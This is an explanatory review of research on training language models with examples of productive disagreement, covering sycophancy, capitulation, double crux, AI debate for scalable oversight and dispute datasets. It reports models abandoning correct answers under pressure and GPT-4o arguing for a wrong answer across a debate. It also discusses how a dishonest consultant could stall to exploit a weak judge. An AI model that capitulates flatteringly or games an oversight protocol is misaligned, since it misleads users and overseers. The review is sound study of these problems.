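# Training AI models on examples of productive disagreement

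## What productive disagreement is, and why models would be trained on it

Productive disagreement is an exchange between parties with different views that leaves at least one of them, or an onlooker, better informed, whether or not they end up agreeing. Several groups of researchers want language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn from examples of it. The examples would be transcripts in which people or models give up a view in response to good arguments but not bad ones, and work out which point their disagreement depends on. This is different from annotator disagreement, in which people who label data for machine learning give the same item different labels.

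A model can abandon a correct answer in response to a bad argument. For example, a user asks a model for 18 − 12, and the model answers 6. The user objects that there are seven whole numbers from 12 to 18, so the difference must be 7. This is wrong because the user has counted both endpoints, while the difference is the number of steps between them. The model nevertheless apologises, thanks the user for the correction and changes its answer to 7.

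Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, tested this situation with problems in mathematics, logic and common sense. They kept only the problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly, generated a wrong solution to each, and had a second copy of ChatGPT play a user who believed it. They counted a conversation as a failure if both sides had settled on a wrong answer after two rounds of discussion. ChatGPT failed in at least one of two conversations on 22% to over 70% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. Uncertainty about the original answer explained little of this, since the failure rate stayed high even on problems that ChatGPT had solved in nine out of nine fresh attempts.

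### Four situations

A model that never changed its mind would have passed that test perfectly, because the simulated user was always wrong. A fuller test also needs challenges (messages that dispute a position and give reasons) from someone who is right. The model and the challenger can each be right or wrong, which gives four situations.

| Who is right | Example | Right action | Name of the failure |
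|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Model answers 6, user argues for 7 | Keep the answer | Capitulation |
| Challenger only | Model answers 5, user argues for 6 | Change to the challenger's answer | Stubbornness |
| Both | Model answers 6, user also gets 6 but attacks the working | Keep the answer, and repair the working if the objection is sound | Capitulation, if the model drops the 6 |
| Neither | Model answers 5, user argues for 7 | Work the problem out again | No settled name |

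Holding means keeping one's answer after a challenge, and yielding means changing it. Neither is good or bad in itself. Capitulation is giving up a correct answer after a mistaken challenge, and stubbornness is keeping a wrong answer after a correct challenge. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, sort exchanges into the same four situations and use the term "dialectical competence" for the ability to hold and yield at the right times. Their scoring differs slightly. They also count a model as stubborn if it responds to a correct challenge by swapping one wrong answer for another. When both sides are wrong, they double the credit for a correct final answer because the model must find it itself.

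A model can do well on a test that measures only capitulation by never changing its answer, or on one that measures only stubbornness by always adopting the challenger's answer. The two small open models that Abbasloo and Cheng started from would have done well on a test of stubbornness alone, since they ended on the right answer in 84% and 93% of the cases where only the challenger was right. But they kept their own right answers in just 53% and 25% of the cases where the challenger was wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly counted abandoned correct answers and left out corrections of wrong ones.

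### Sycophancy

Capitulation happens in one exchange, whereas sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, regardless of the evidence. Researchers have measured sycophancy in different ways, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several, including agreement with false claims, support for a user's existing politics and endorsement of what a user did in a personal quarrel. On questions with a known answer, sycophancy can be regressive, where the model follows the user from a right answer to a wrong one, or progressive, where it follows the user from a wrong answer to a right one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measure regressive sycophancy because the progressive kind is not clearly an error.

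Sycophancy is usually explained by saying that models want approval, or at least that training has rewarded them for getting it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer another explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They added a false claim to factual questions and varied its source. Models followed the claim when it came from the user, but far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. It made little difference whether the models believed that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. On this account, a sycophantic model is revising its answer in light of new information, which is generally useful, but it gives a bare assertion too much weight.

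If that is right, cures for sycophancy can also make models less responsive to reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer, using questions in which the suggestion was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude Opus 5 followed the user much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% of the time against 78%), but it also followed a source described as reliable much less often (27% against 98%). System prompts that warned against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt suggestions, whether they came from users or from sources described as reliable.

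Shapira and colleagues also raise a difficulty for the table of four situations. They judge a change of mind by the evidence available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported guess can be right by luck. A training set that grades only final answers will therefore sometimes reward a model for following a lucky guess. These errors may average out over many examples, provided that good arguments lead to right answers more often than bad ones do, which the dataset builder has to ensure.

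### Three standards for "productive"

The four situations require a known correct answer. Most disagreements between people lack one, so researchers have used other standards to judge whether they went well.

One way to judge whether a disagreement was productive is by how it ended. In *I Beg to Differ*, De Kock and Vlachos (2021) treated Wikipedia disputes as unconstructive if the editors took them to a mediator, though they conceded that some editors may not know they can. People who practise double crux, a conversation technique from the Center for Applied Rationality, try to find the crux of a disagreement, which is an underlying premise or sub-question that, if settled, would change a party's mind. In *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, the minimum goal is for both sides to agree on where they disagree and, ideally, on a test that could settle it. One commenter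 there gives the example of two people who disagree about school uniforms but both care about students' welfare. They may end the conversation still disagreeing, but having found that they differ over whether uniforms reduce embarrassment, which they can then look up.

Another standard is how the parties conducted themselves. The best-developed version is conversational receptiveness, which Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, define as the use of language to communicate a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. It has four main ingredients:

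- hedging one's claims ("X is partly true");
- stating points of agreement;
- acknowledging the other person's view, preferably by restating it;
- putting things in positive rather than negative terms.

Yeomans and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In a separate study, readers found writers who followed a "receptiveness recipe" more persuasive and more attractive as future collaborators. The research studies what people say rather than what they privately feel, and *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* justifies this choice by noting that language is easy to observe and count. Receptiveness is also different from good manners. According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people told to sound receptive fall back on politeness and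 formality instead of engaging, and a guide from Northwestern University describes the aim as making the other person feel heard.

Receptiveness is an awkward basis for training data because the rules for it discourage words that people use to give reasons. Julia Minson and her colleague Heather Sulejman turned the research into rules for DebateMate, a chatbot on which students practise. Under these rules, which appear in OpenAI's *AI as a conversation partner and coach*, the goal is not common ground, compromise or a solution, and the speaker should avoid explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore". *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a line of research that found the opposite pattern in online comments, where constructive comments contain more connectives and reasoning verbs, and less hedging.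 In the paper's own experiment, people in India and the United States and GPT-4 chose between pairs of comments on divisive threads. Both leaned toward comments that balanced opposing viewpoints over comments that built a logical case, but GPT-4 was 2.46 times as likely as people to do so, and people gave more weight to logic and facts. A model like GPT-4 may therefore select for tone if it is used to choose training examples.

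The last standard is whether beliefs moved toward the truth. If there is an answer key, we can check this by comparing the answers given before and after the exchange against it.

The subtraction example from the beginning shows how badly the standards can conflict. The exchange ended in agreement and the model graciously acknowledged the user's point, but both parties left believing that 18 − 12 is 7. If the model had curtly replied that the user had counted both ends, and the user had left annoyed, the exchange would have failed the standards for ending and conduct, yet an onlooker could have learned something from it. Defining productive disagreement by who ends up better informed puts truth first and treats a good ending and good conduct as things that may help.

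Courteous conduct need not compete with independent judgement, though. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, separate the two with the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would judge to be bad. The model can warmly say that the poem is excellent, or warmly say that it has important flaws. They call the second reply receptive independence. Some common measures of sycophancy do not reliably distinguish the two replies, because they penalise validation and positivity. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite blunt human comments on personal conflicts to be more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply. Filtering a dataset by such a score would remove many of its most courteous disagreements.

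The same experiments suggest that training on manner alone could make models more deferential. Isley and colleagues measured deference by having a model judge each conflict twice, once as the user told it and once in a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the user's version made no difference on balance, and a higher score means it led to milder verdicts. Simply telling the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their judgement first and then softened only the wording, the scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50.

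### Why train for it, and how

Training a model to answer questions more accurately doesn't necessarily teach it to disagree productively. When Abbasloo and Cheng trained their two models for accuracy alone, the models gave better first answers but still gave up correct answers under challenge at close to the original rate. These are small models, and the result may not carry over to larger ones. But ordinary accuracy training gives a model no practice in handling objections, because they come after the first answer, whether from a user or from another program in a team of AI agents.

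Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then apply the methods discussed here.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example texts. For the opening case, someone would write or find a transcript in which the assistant explains that the user has counted both endpoints and keeps its answer of 6. Training then makes each word of that reply more probable after that objection. The model learns whatever the examples have in common. If the assistant keeps its answer in every transcript, the model can learn to do the same regardless of whether the objection is right, so the data must also contain transcripts in which the assistant first says 5 and rightly changes its answer after the user objects.

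In preference training, a rater compares two responses to the same message and marks the better one. Here the rater would prefer the explanation with the answer 6 to the apology with the answer 7. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model to predict such choices, then uses it to score the main model's replies. Direct preference optimisation trains the main model on the pairs of responses themselves, without the second model. The main model learns from the differences between the two responses, so if the wrong one is also warmer, the model may learn to be cold.

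Many researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, because people often like a well-written sycophantic reply. Yang and colleagues tested this on three families of open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. This suggests that careless example transcripts could contribute to sycophancy. The largest model tested had eight billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the biggest commercial systems.

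With a verifiable reward, nobody has to write the good reply. The model produces several replies to the user's objection, and a program compares the final answer in each with the known correct one. Replies that end on 6 rather than 7 get a reward, and reinforcement learning makes such replies more probable. The objections must sometimes be right and sometimes wrong, for the same reason as before. Abbasloo and Cheng get them by having the model argue against its own first answer without seeing the correct one. The method's weakness is that the program checks only the final answer, so a reply that reaches 6 through nonsense gets the same reward as one that finds the flaw in the user's count.

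### How far the skill might carry

A model that has learned to defend 18 − 12 = 6 may have learned something about arguments in general, or only about this calculation. Models can show different degrees of transfer, which is improvement on topics, opponents or tasks that were not in the training data.

- New people on the same topics. The model trains on some people's arguments about school uniforms and then meets other people's. It can do well here by remembering the usual claims.
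- New topics in the same format. The test moves from uniforms to animal research, but the objection still arrives in the same place and the same form.
- New opponents. The challenges come from a person or model whose way of arguing was absent from training, and who may be much more skilled.
- New kinds of task. The model has to do something other than defend an answer, such as revising a plan after a colleague objects, or finding the crux in a dispute between two other people.
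- From questions with an answer key to contested ones. The model trains on sums or science questions, and the test is whether it argues better about medical aid in dying.

Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. The models that Abbasloo and Cheng trained only on self-generated objections kept their advantage against new opponents (almost all of fifteen outside challengers) and on new topics (public benchmarks that included mathematics and code). But the format hardly changed. In both training and testing, the model received a challenge and an instruction to rule on it before answering. Abbasloo and Cheng leave open whether their method could work where no program can check the answer.

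Deference is hard to measure on contested questions because, as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) points out, there is no right answer to violate. Reasonable people differ on them. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, participants sided with the person asking for advice 27% of the time even on posts where the top human comment and a model had both found that person in the wrong. Isley and colleagues therefore check whether a model's verdict changes depending on which side tells the story. This check can expose deference without an answer key, but a model could pass it by giving the same bad verdict both times.

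## What the proposals ask for, and what one example would contain

People who want AI systems to argue, or to learn from arguments, have several aims. Some want help supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Others want models that look for the crux of a dispute, reason better on questions without an answer key, or keep a correct answer when a user doubts it. The aim determines what a dataset must record. A transcript that shows only who won a debate may help with supervision but does little for the other aims.

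### Who proposes it, and to what end

Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a solution. Two AI agents argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge decides which has won. Developers can then use the verdicts to train the agents. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that debate relies mainly on the idea that telling a lie is harder than refuting one. A judge who could not have found the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when an opponent points it out. Irving and his co-authors said they did not know whether people would be good enough judges.

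Jiang and colleagues object that debate rewards a model for persuading the judge, whether or not the model is right. They propose that the two models work together to find where they disagree and why. *Better debates* (2023), a blog post, similarly suggests that people debate without sides, a vote or a fixed proposition, and think aloud together. They would start with concrete questions on which there is plenty of data, such as whether to take a particular dietary supplement.

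Forethought, a research organisation, is more concerned with questions that have no known answers, including much of philosophy and long-range forecasting. Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) suggests finding ways of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then applying them to the others. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes how this might work for forecasting. Developers would tell different systems to reason in different ways about events up to a year away, wait to see which forecasts came true, and teach models the ways of reasoning that did best. They would then rely on those lessons for events many years away. Forethought wants lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, because these are easier to apply sensibly to new questions.

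Abbasloo and Cheng have everyday assistants in mind, whose users disagree with them as a matter of course.

Few of these people have specified a dataset. Forethought says that creating relevant datasets could be "super important" but does not describe one. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, contains the most detailed plan. They want each record to include the full dialogue, the evidence the debaters cited, and the judge's decision with reasons, because existing collections rarely have all of these together. They mainly want to model the biases of human judges, such as giving too much weight to whatever they heard first. Developers could then train debaters with realistic judges in mind. Another group has already collected expert ratings of critiques of philosophical and similar arguments, and offers them to other researchers in *Conceptual reasoning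 dataset v0.1 available*.

Other proposals involve training but no fixed set of examples. Aaron Sandoval suggested in a forum comment that developers could reward a model for how well it contributes to a group discussion with other models. Paul Bricman trained a model called DebateGPT as part of a project on debate and truth.

Many suggestions that sound similar don't involve training. *Better debates* is a set of rules for people. *Dan Hopkins's Shortform* (2023) proposes a repository of the best arguments on all sides of controversial issues, which a chatbot would use as background while answering. Double crux is a technique for human conversation, and Jiang and colleagues' method is a set of prompts. These suggestions are still useful for designing a dataset because they describe in some detail what a good exchange would look like.

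### Double crux, step by step

Suppose a teacher believes that middle-school students should wear uniforms, and a parent disagrees. Call the teacher's claim A. An early post by Duncan Sabien, *Double Crux — A Strategy for Mutual Understanding*, tells them to look for another statement, B, about which they also disagree. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. B is a double crux if both of these hold:

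- the teacher would give up A on learning that B is false;
- the parent would accept A on learning that B is true.

Together, these commitments mean that A stands or falls with B. Sabien counts finding B as success, even before anyone has checked it.

Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a later version for the Center for Applied Rationality's handbook, gives five steps.

1. Find a disagreement. It can be one of degree, as when one person thinks a claim 60% likely and the other 90%.
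2. Make it concrete. The parties define their terms and choose a test case. An argument about whether someone should be more outgoing becomes an argument about whether he should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person works out what would change their own mind, then compares notes with the other. The early post recommends doing this separately at first, so that neither person anchors on the other's ideas.
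4. Check the candidate. Each person imagines that B has turned out the other way and asks whether they would really change their mind about A.
5. Repeat. B often rests on a further disagreement, so the parties continue until they reach something they can look up or test.

The technique requires both sides to be candid. In an ordinary argument, people have a reason to hide the belief that their view depends on. Sabien's example is someone who lists it among eleven supporting points, hoping the opponent will waste time on the other ten.

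Sabien calls the method preliminary and says it has not yet been formally studied. It can fail when someone holds a belief for eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, and so has no single crux. It can also fail when someone names B as their crux for A, but their view of A doesn't change when B is refuted, which means B was never their crux. A commenter on the handbook version describes people without medical knowledge who argued about something like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, and who searched their own beliefs for a crux when they could have opened a textbook. Each record in a dataset therefore needs room for several cruxes and for outside evidence, and some way to check whether a stated crux was real.

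### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang and colleagues turned these ideas into a procedure for language models, which they call Disagreement Resolution. Two strong models, the consultants, separately answer a multiple-choice question. If their answers differ, each reads the other's reasoning, then lists every concrete conflict between the two arguments and which consultant has the stronger case on each. Each consultant then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, writes a new explanation, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high. The process stops when the consultants agree, or after five turns. A weaker model, the judge, then reads their final positions and chooses an answer.

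On each turn, a consultant can make one of four moves. Their names match the terms used so far, except that Jiang and colleagues call capitulation "overthinking."

| Answer before | Answer after | Name of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Persistence |
| Wrong | Right | Recovery |
| Right | Wrong | Overthinking |
| Wrong | Wrong | Stubbornness |

The exchange can end with both consultants right (truth consensus), both wrong (an agreement trap), or still divided (disagreement collapse). In standard debate, each side must defend its original answer throughout, so the two sides always end divided.

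A simple calculation shows why Disagreement Resolution might help a weak judge. Let *T* be the share of exchanges that end in truth consensus, *F* the share that end in an agreement trap, and *D* the share that end divided. If the judge accepts any consensus and picks the right side of a divided pair with probability *q*, its accuracy is roughly *T* + *qD*. In debate, *D* is 1, so accuracy is *q*, which is one half for a judge who can only guess. For such a judge, Disagreement Resolution does better when *T* + *D*/2 is more than one half. Since the three shares add up to 1, this happens exactly when *T* is larger than *F*, meaning the consultants agree on the truth more often than they agree on a mistake.

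Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 questions, at graduate level or harder, where exactly one of the two consultants started with the right answer. They used two pairs of consultants and two small models as judges. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
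|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge reads a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge reads two separate arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge reads a Disagreement Resolution exchange | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger consultant, no judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

In the main result, judges scored 62.1% with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate. Disagreement Resolution scored higher in ten of the twelve combinations of consultants, judge and question set. But choosing between the two consultants at random would have scored 50%, so debate was a weak baseline. Always trusting the stronger consultant would have scored slightly higher than Disagreement Resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judges also did better when they read two separate arguments with no discussion.

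Part of the gain might come from the weaker consultant giving in to the stronger one. Jiang and colleagues checked this by discarding questions until each consultant was right about half the time. Averaged over the twelve combinations, Disagreement Resolution then scored 58.8% and debate 42.4%. The discussion itself therefore seems to account for some, but not all, of the gain.

The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of exchanges, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. It therefore almost never corrected a mistake they agreed on. The consultants often agreed on wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard problems. Claude Sonnet 4 had been right on 63.6% of the questions where it and GPT-4o disagreed, but after the two had talked, the judges were right on only about 38%.

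The counts of the four moves suggest why, since most of the models gave up right answers almost as often as wrong ones. GPT-4o gave up 86% of its right answers and 87% of its wrong ones, so its changes of mind carried almost no information about who was right. The figures were 44% and 49% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 59% and 69% for GLM-4.6. Only Kimi K2 Thinking showed a large difference, at 27% and 48%. The prompt told the models to compare the arguments carefully, but most of them still could not reliably tell when to keep an answer and when to change it, which is the skill that a dataset of good disagreements is supposed to teach.

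Jiang and colleagues changed only the prompts, so they did not test whether training could teach models to discriminate better. They name training as future work. Accuracy on one set of questions stayed between 66.7% and 68.3% whether they told a consultant to seek agreement or to resist it. They assume that both consultants follow their instructions and reason honestly. All four consultants are older models, and newer ones may discriminate better.

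### The case for adversarial debate

Jiang and colleagues say that debate and Disagreement Resolution are about equally vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they did not test this, and Disagreement Resolution may be more vulnerable. In Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest consultant could refuse to change its answer and wait for the other to give in. This would usually work against a partner like GPT-4o, which gave up most of its right answers, and the judge would then see two experts in agreement. In a debate, the honest side cannot concede, so the judge at least sees the objection.

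One of the paper's examples shows the value of this. The puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and to pick the correct intermediate result from a list. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7. GPT-4o answered 6, as did GPT-4o-mini when it judged without help. In the debate, GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds, calling it simpler and more intuitive. The only way it gave to reach 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which uses only three of the four numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed this out, and GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict to 3/7.

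The debaters in the main comparison had no training in debate, and the experimenters used each debater's first argument. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that judges are better at picking out the truth when the debaters are more persuasive, but reply that most of the encouraging results come from experiments in which the debaters could read a document that the judge could not. The judge in those experiments lacks information, whereas the judge of a very capable AI system may be unable to follow the argument.

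Stronger judges also benefited more from debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points ahead for the weakest judges, but debate was about three points ahead for the others. Human judges may differ from weak models too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared the two on unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Judges started with either a true or a false general view of the topic, and debaters then argued over a narrower claim. Debate corrected the humans' judgments but not the weaker models'. Since Jiang and colleagues used only models as judges, their result may understate how much debate can help people.

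Debate transcripts are still not good examples for a model to copy. GPT-4o's half of the puzzle debate consists of five rounds of bad reasons for a wrong answer, and a model fine-tuned on it would learn to write similar ones. The transcript is useful for training a judge, or for training another model to resist mistaken challenges.

### What a record needs

For every aim, an example must include the question, one party's position, the challenge to it, and the replies in order. Liu and colleagues would also link each piece of evidence to its source. If a model wrote any of the messages, they would keep the prompt.

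Someone training an assistant to keep correct answers also needs the correct answer, because the same words of agreement can mean that the assistant has corrected a mistake or given up a correct answer. The supervision researcher needs it to check whether the judge chose well. Where no correct answer exists, the example has to rely more on quality ratings. These should rate qualities such as the strength of the challenge and the courtesy of the reply separately, so that a polite but empty message does not get a high overall mark. An example of a debate should also include the judge's verdict and reasons.

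The crux field is for those who want models to find the question whose answer would change the parties' positions. The prompt for Disagreement Resolution produces a list of conflicts, but a model can list six conflicts without saying which of them, if any, would change its answer. A record should therefore include how each party would respond if the crux were resolved either way.

Comparing each party's belief before and after the exchange shows whether anyone's mind changed. The collector has to ask each party privately, because people concede points out of politeness and debaters argue for sides they were assigned. A percentage is a better answer than a word such as "high". In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GLM-4.6's confidence ratings were close to what it would have produced by saying "high" on every turn, whether it was right or wrong. If the party is a model, the collector can also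 ask it the same question many times in fresh conversations and count the answers.

The recorded reason for a change of mind matters most on questions without an answer key, where a rater has to decide whether the argument justified the change. When the answer is known, the reason can also show that someone switched to the right answer for a bad reason. People do not always know why they changed their minds, so the rater can treat the recorded reason as a clue but not as proof.

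Labeling each example with its topic and source lets researchers test transfer by training on some topics and arguers and keeping others back for testing. Researchers can use human exchanges only with consent. Liu and colleagues require it from participants in new studies, and they add that anyone debating a language model must know that they are debating one.

### One record filled in

The following record is invented, including the people, their beliefs and the ratings.

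| Field | Invented entry | Aim that most needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Household fuel use | All, for testing transfer |
| Question | A family drives its van and its car 10,000 miles a year each. It can replace the van, which does 10 miles per gallon, with one that does 20, or the car, which does 25, with one that does 50. Which saves more fuel? | All |
| Position | Ruth says the car, because it gains 25 miles per gallon and the van gains only 10. | All |
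| Challenge | Omar says the van, because it burns far more fuel to begin with. | All |
| Replies | Ruth objects that both replacements double the miles per gallon, so it makes no difference which vehicle burns more now. Omar answers that half of a large amount is more than half of a small one: the van drops from 1,000 gallons a year to 500, and the car from 400 to 200. Ruth checks the figures and changes her answer to the van. | All |
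| Crux | Does each extra mile per gallon save the same amount of fuel, whatever the vehicle did before? Ruth thinks so and Omar does not. If it does, Omar would choose the car. If it does not, Ruth would drop her argument for the car. | Finding cruxes |
| Private belief that the van saves more | Ruth: 20% before, 97% after. Omar: 85% before, 99% after. | Finding cruxes; questions without an answer key |
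| Reason for change | Ruth says she had treated miles per gallon as a measure of fuel saved, and the gallon figures showed her that it is not. | Questions without an answer key |
| Correct answer | The van, which saves 500 gallons against 200 | Keeping correct answers; supervision |
| Quality ratings, out of 5 | Omar's challenge: 3, right but without figures. Omar's reply: 5. Ruth's objection: 3, a fair point that misses the difference in amounts. Courtesy: 4 for both. | Questions without an answer key; supervision |
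| Source and consent | Typed conversation between two adult volunteers, who both agreed to its publication and to its use in training | All |

The crux has a definite answer. Over 10,000 miles, going from 10 to 11 miles per gallon saves about 91 gallons, while going from 25 to 26 saves about 15.

### Three ways to train on it

For supervised fine-tuning, the developer puts the model in one party's place. In Omar's place, the input is the question, Omar's first message and Ruth's objection, and the model learns to produce Omar's reply with the gallon figures, an example of holding. In Ruth's place, the input also includes that reply, and the model learns to produce her change of answer and the reason for it, an example of yielding. The developer should train only on the chosen reply, because otherwise the model also learns to write Ruth's mistaken opening.

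A preference pair needs a good reply and a worse one. The record does not contain the worse reply, so a person or a model has to write it. In a worse reply, Omar would agree that doubling makes the two replacements equal, or Ruth would insist that 25 is more than 10 and keep the car. The worse reply should match the better one in length and warmth.

For a rewarded task, the developer gives the model the question, one party's answer and the other's challenge, and lets it write its own reply. A program then checks the final answer. Since there are only two vehicles, a guess would be right half the time, so the task should also ask for the gallons saved. The program can also reward well-judged confidence. Suppose the model states a probability *p* that the van saves more. The reward could be 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the van is the right choice, as it is here, and 1 − *p*² if it isn't. Ruth's 20% would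 then earn 0.36 and her 97% would earn more than 0.99. Under these rules, a model does best on average by stating the probability it really assigns.

Rewarding a model for finding the crux is harder, because two people can word the same crux differently. One option is for the developer to tell a fresh copy of the model the answer to the proposed crux, without the rest of the discussion, and see whether its answer to the main question changes. If Ruth and Omar had argued about school uniforms, the correct-answer field would be blank, and the program could not check the final answer. The record could still supply a fine-tuning example and a preference pair, but someone would have to decide whether Ruth was right to change her mind.

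## Using disagreements that people have already had

The cheapest way to get transcripts of disagreements is to collect old ones. Large collections exist from Reddit, Wikipedia and American school and college debating. Nobody built them to teach a model how to disagree, and any measure of success they include is a rough stand-in, such as whether someone said their view had changed.

### Reddit users who say when they change their minds

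ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. It opened in January 2013 and had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). Posters must give their reasons in at least 500 characters and then talk to the challengers. If an argument changes a poster's view, the poster replies to it with a delta (Δ) and explains how and why the view changed.

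In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected the forum's discussions up to August 2015. Their dataset contains 20,626 discussions, with about 1.26 million posts and replies.

The delta is an unusually good label because it comes from the person whose mind changed and points to a particular argument. *Changing Views* (2019) notes that an outsider cannot tell which argument persuaded someone unless that person says so. The poster's explanation can also include why they changed their mind, which the other archives lack.

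In one discussion, the poster thought that drivers should choose their own speed as long as they weren't reckless. One challenger asked who would decide what counts as reckless, and how courts and insurers would assign blame after a crash. Another wrote that a driver doing 65 miles per hour who comes up behind one doing 40 barely has time to react, so drivers need to know what speed to expect from others. The poster gave the delta to the second challenger. Both objections are reasonable, and the delta doesn't show that the first was worse. The poster may have already considered the first objection, or may have found the second easier to picture.

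Tan and colleagues assembled 4,263 pairs like this one, in which two challengers made similar arguments against the same post and only one won a delta. The pairs already have the form of preference data, but a model trained on them could easily learn that longer replies are better, because length alone predicted many of the winners. A model given only the number of words in each challenger's opening reply picked the winner 60% of the time, and 66% when it was given the word count for all the challenger's replies in that line of argument. A model that compared the wording of the opening reply with the wording of the post reached 65%. Winning replies tended to use content words that the poster had not used, which may indicate new information. Tan and colleagues were studying style rather than reasoning, and they do not claim that any of these features caused the change of mind.

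In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely as the tenth to win a delta. Some good arguments may therefore have lost because they came late.

A discussion without a delta is harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues found that the poster never awarded a delta in about 70% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster. The challengers may have been wrong, or the poster may have been stubborn or lost interest. *Changing Views* observes that people sometimes hold on to their claims even when they have clearly run out of arguments. The archive therefore has thousands of labelled examples of posters changing their minds, but none of posters being right not to. If a developer fine-tuned a model to take the poster's place using only discussions that ended in a delta, the model would learn to give in every time.

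### Wikipedia disputes

Wikipedia's editors argue on the talk pages attached to articles. Unlike ChangeMyView posters, they have to settle on a text, and they did not come looking for an argument. De Kock and Vlachos collected 7,425 of these disputes, containing 99,907 messages, in a dataset called WikiDisputes.

1. They searched Wikipedia's edit history for dispute tags, the notices that editors add to an article to warn that its accuracy or neutrality is in question. The history shows who added each tag and when.
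2. On the article's talk page, they looked for conversations involving the editor who had added the tag, and took the one closest in time.
3. They dropped conversations with only one participant, fewer than five messages or fewer than 250 words and punctuation marks. They also dropped those with more than 50 messages, which were often flame wars.
4. They added the edit summaries, which are short notes that editors attach to their changes. In a dispute over the article on climate change denial, one editor asks another, "What is infuding?" The word is a slip in an edit summary, so the question makes no sense without it.

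De Kock and Vlachos read 100 of the results and judged 88 to be real disagreements.

De Kock and Vlachos labeled each dispute a success or a failure based on whether the editors took it to a mediator. Of the 386 archived requests that had led to mediation, they matched 201 to conversations that passed their filters, and they counted all the other disputes as constructive. When they read 35 conversations and judged for themselves, they agreed with the label on 25.

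The label can be wrong in either direction. If an editor gives up in disgust, the dispute counts as constructive. Mediators closed 237 of the 386 cases as successes, so some of the disputes that count as unconstructive probably ended well after mediation.

De Kock and Vlachos then tested whether a model could predict escalation from the conversation before the request for mediation. Escalated disputes were longer, with a median of 16 messages against 11, so a model could have done fairly well by counting messages. To prevent this, they matched each escalated dispute with up to ten others of the same length. They measured the average politeness, signs of collaboration, toxicity and sentiment over the conversation, as well as the slope of each, meaning whether it became more or less common as the conversation went on.

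Editors in escalated disputes said "you" and "I" more often, used more greetings on average, and cited Wikipedia's policies more, a habit that other editors call wiki-lawyering. In disputes that did not escalate, editors hedged more, showed more deference, took up one another's ideas with more confidence, and left longer gaps between replies. Their language also became more certain as the conversation went on. Including how the features changed over a conversation improved the predictions, which makes sense because a conversation that starts politely and ends rudely can have the same average politeness as one that starts rudely and ends politely.

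The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of a model's flagged disputes that had escalated, averaged over strict and loose thresholds for flagging.

| What the model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.12 |
| Toxicity | 0.14 |
| Positive and negative words | 0.15 |
| Which words appeared | 0.21 |
| Politeness and collaboration, with slopes | 0.28 |
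| Neural network reading the conversation as one string of words | 0.26 |
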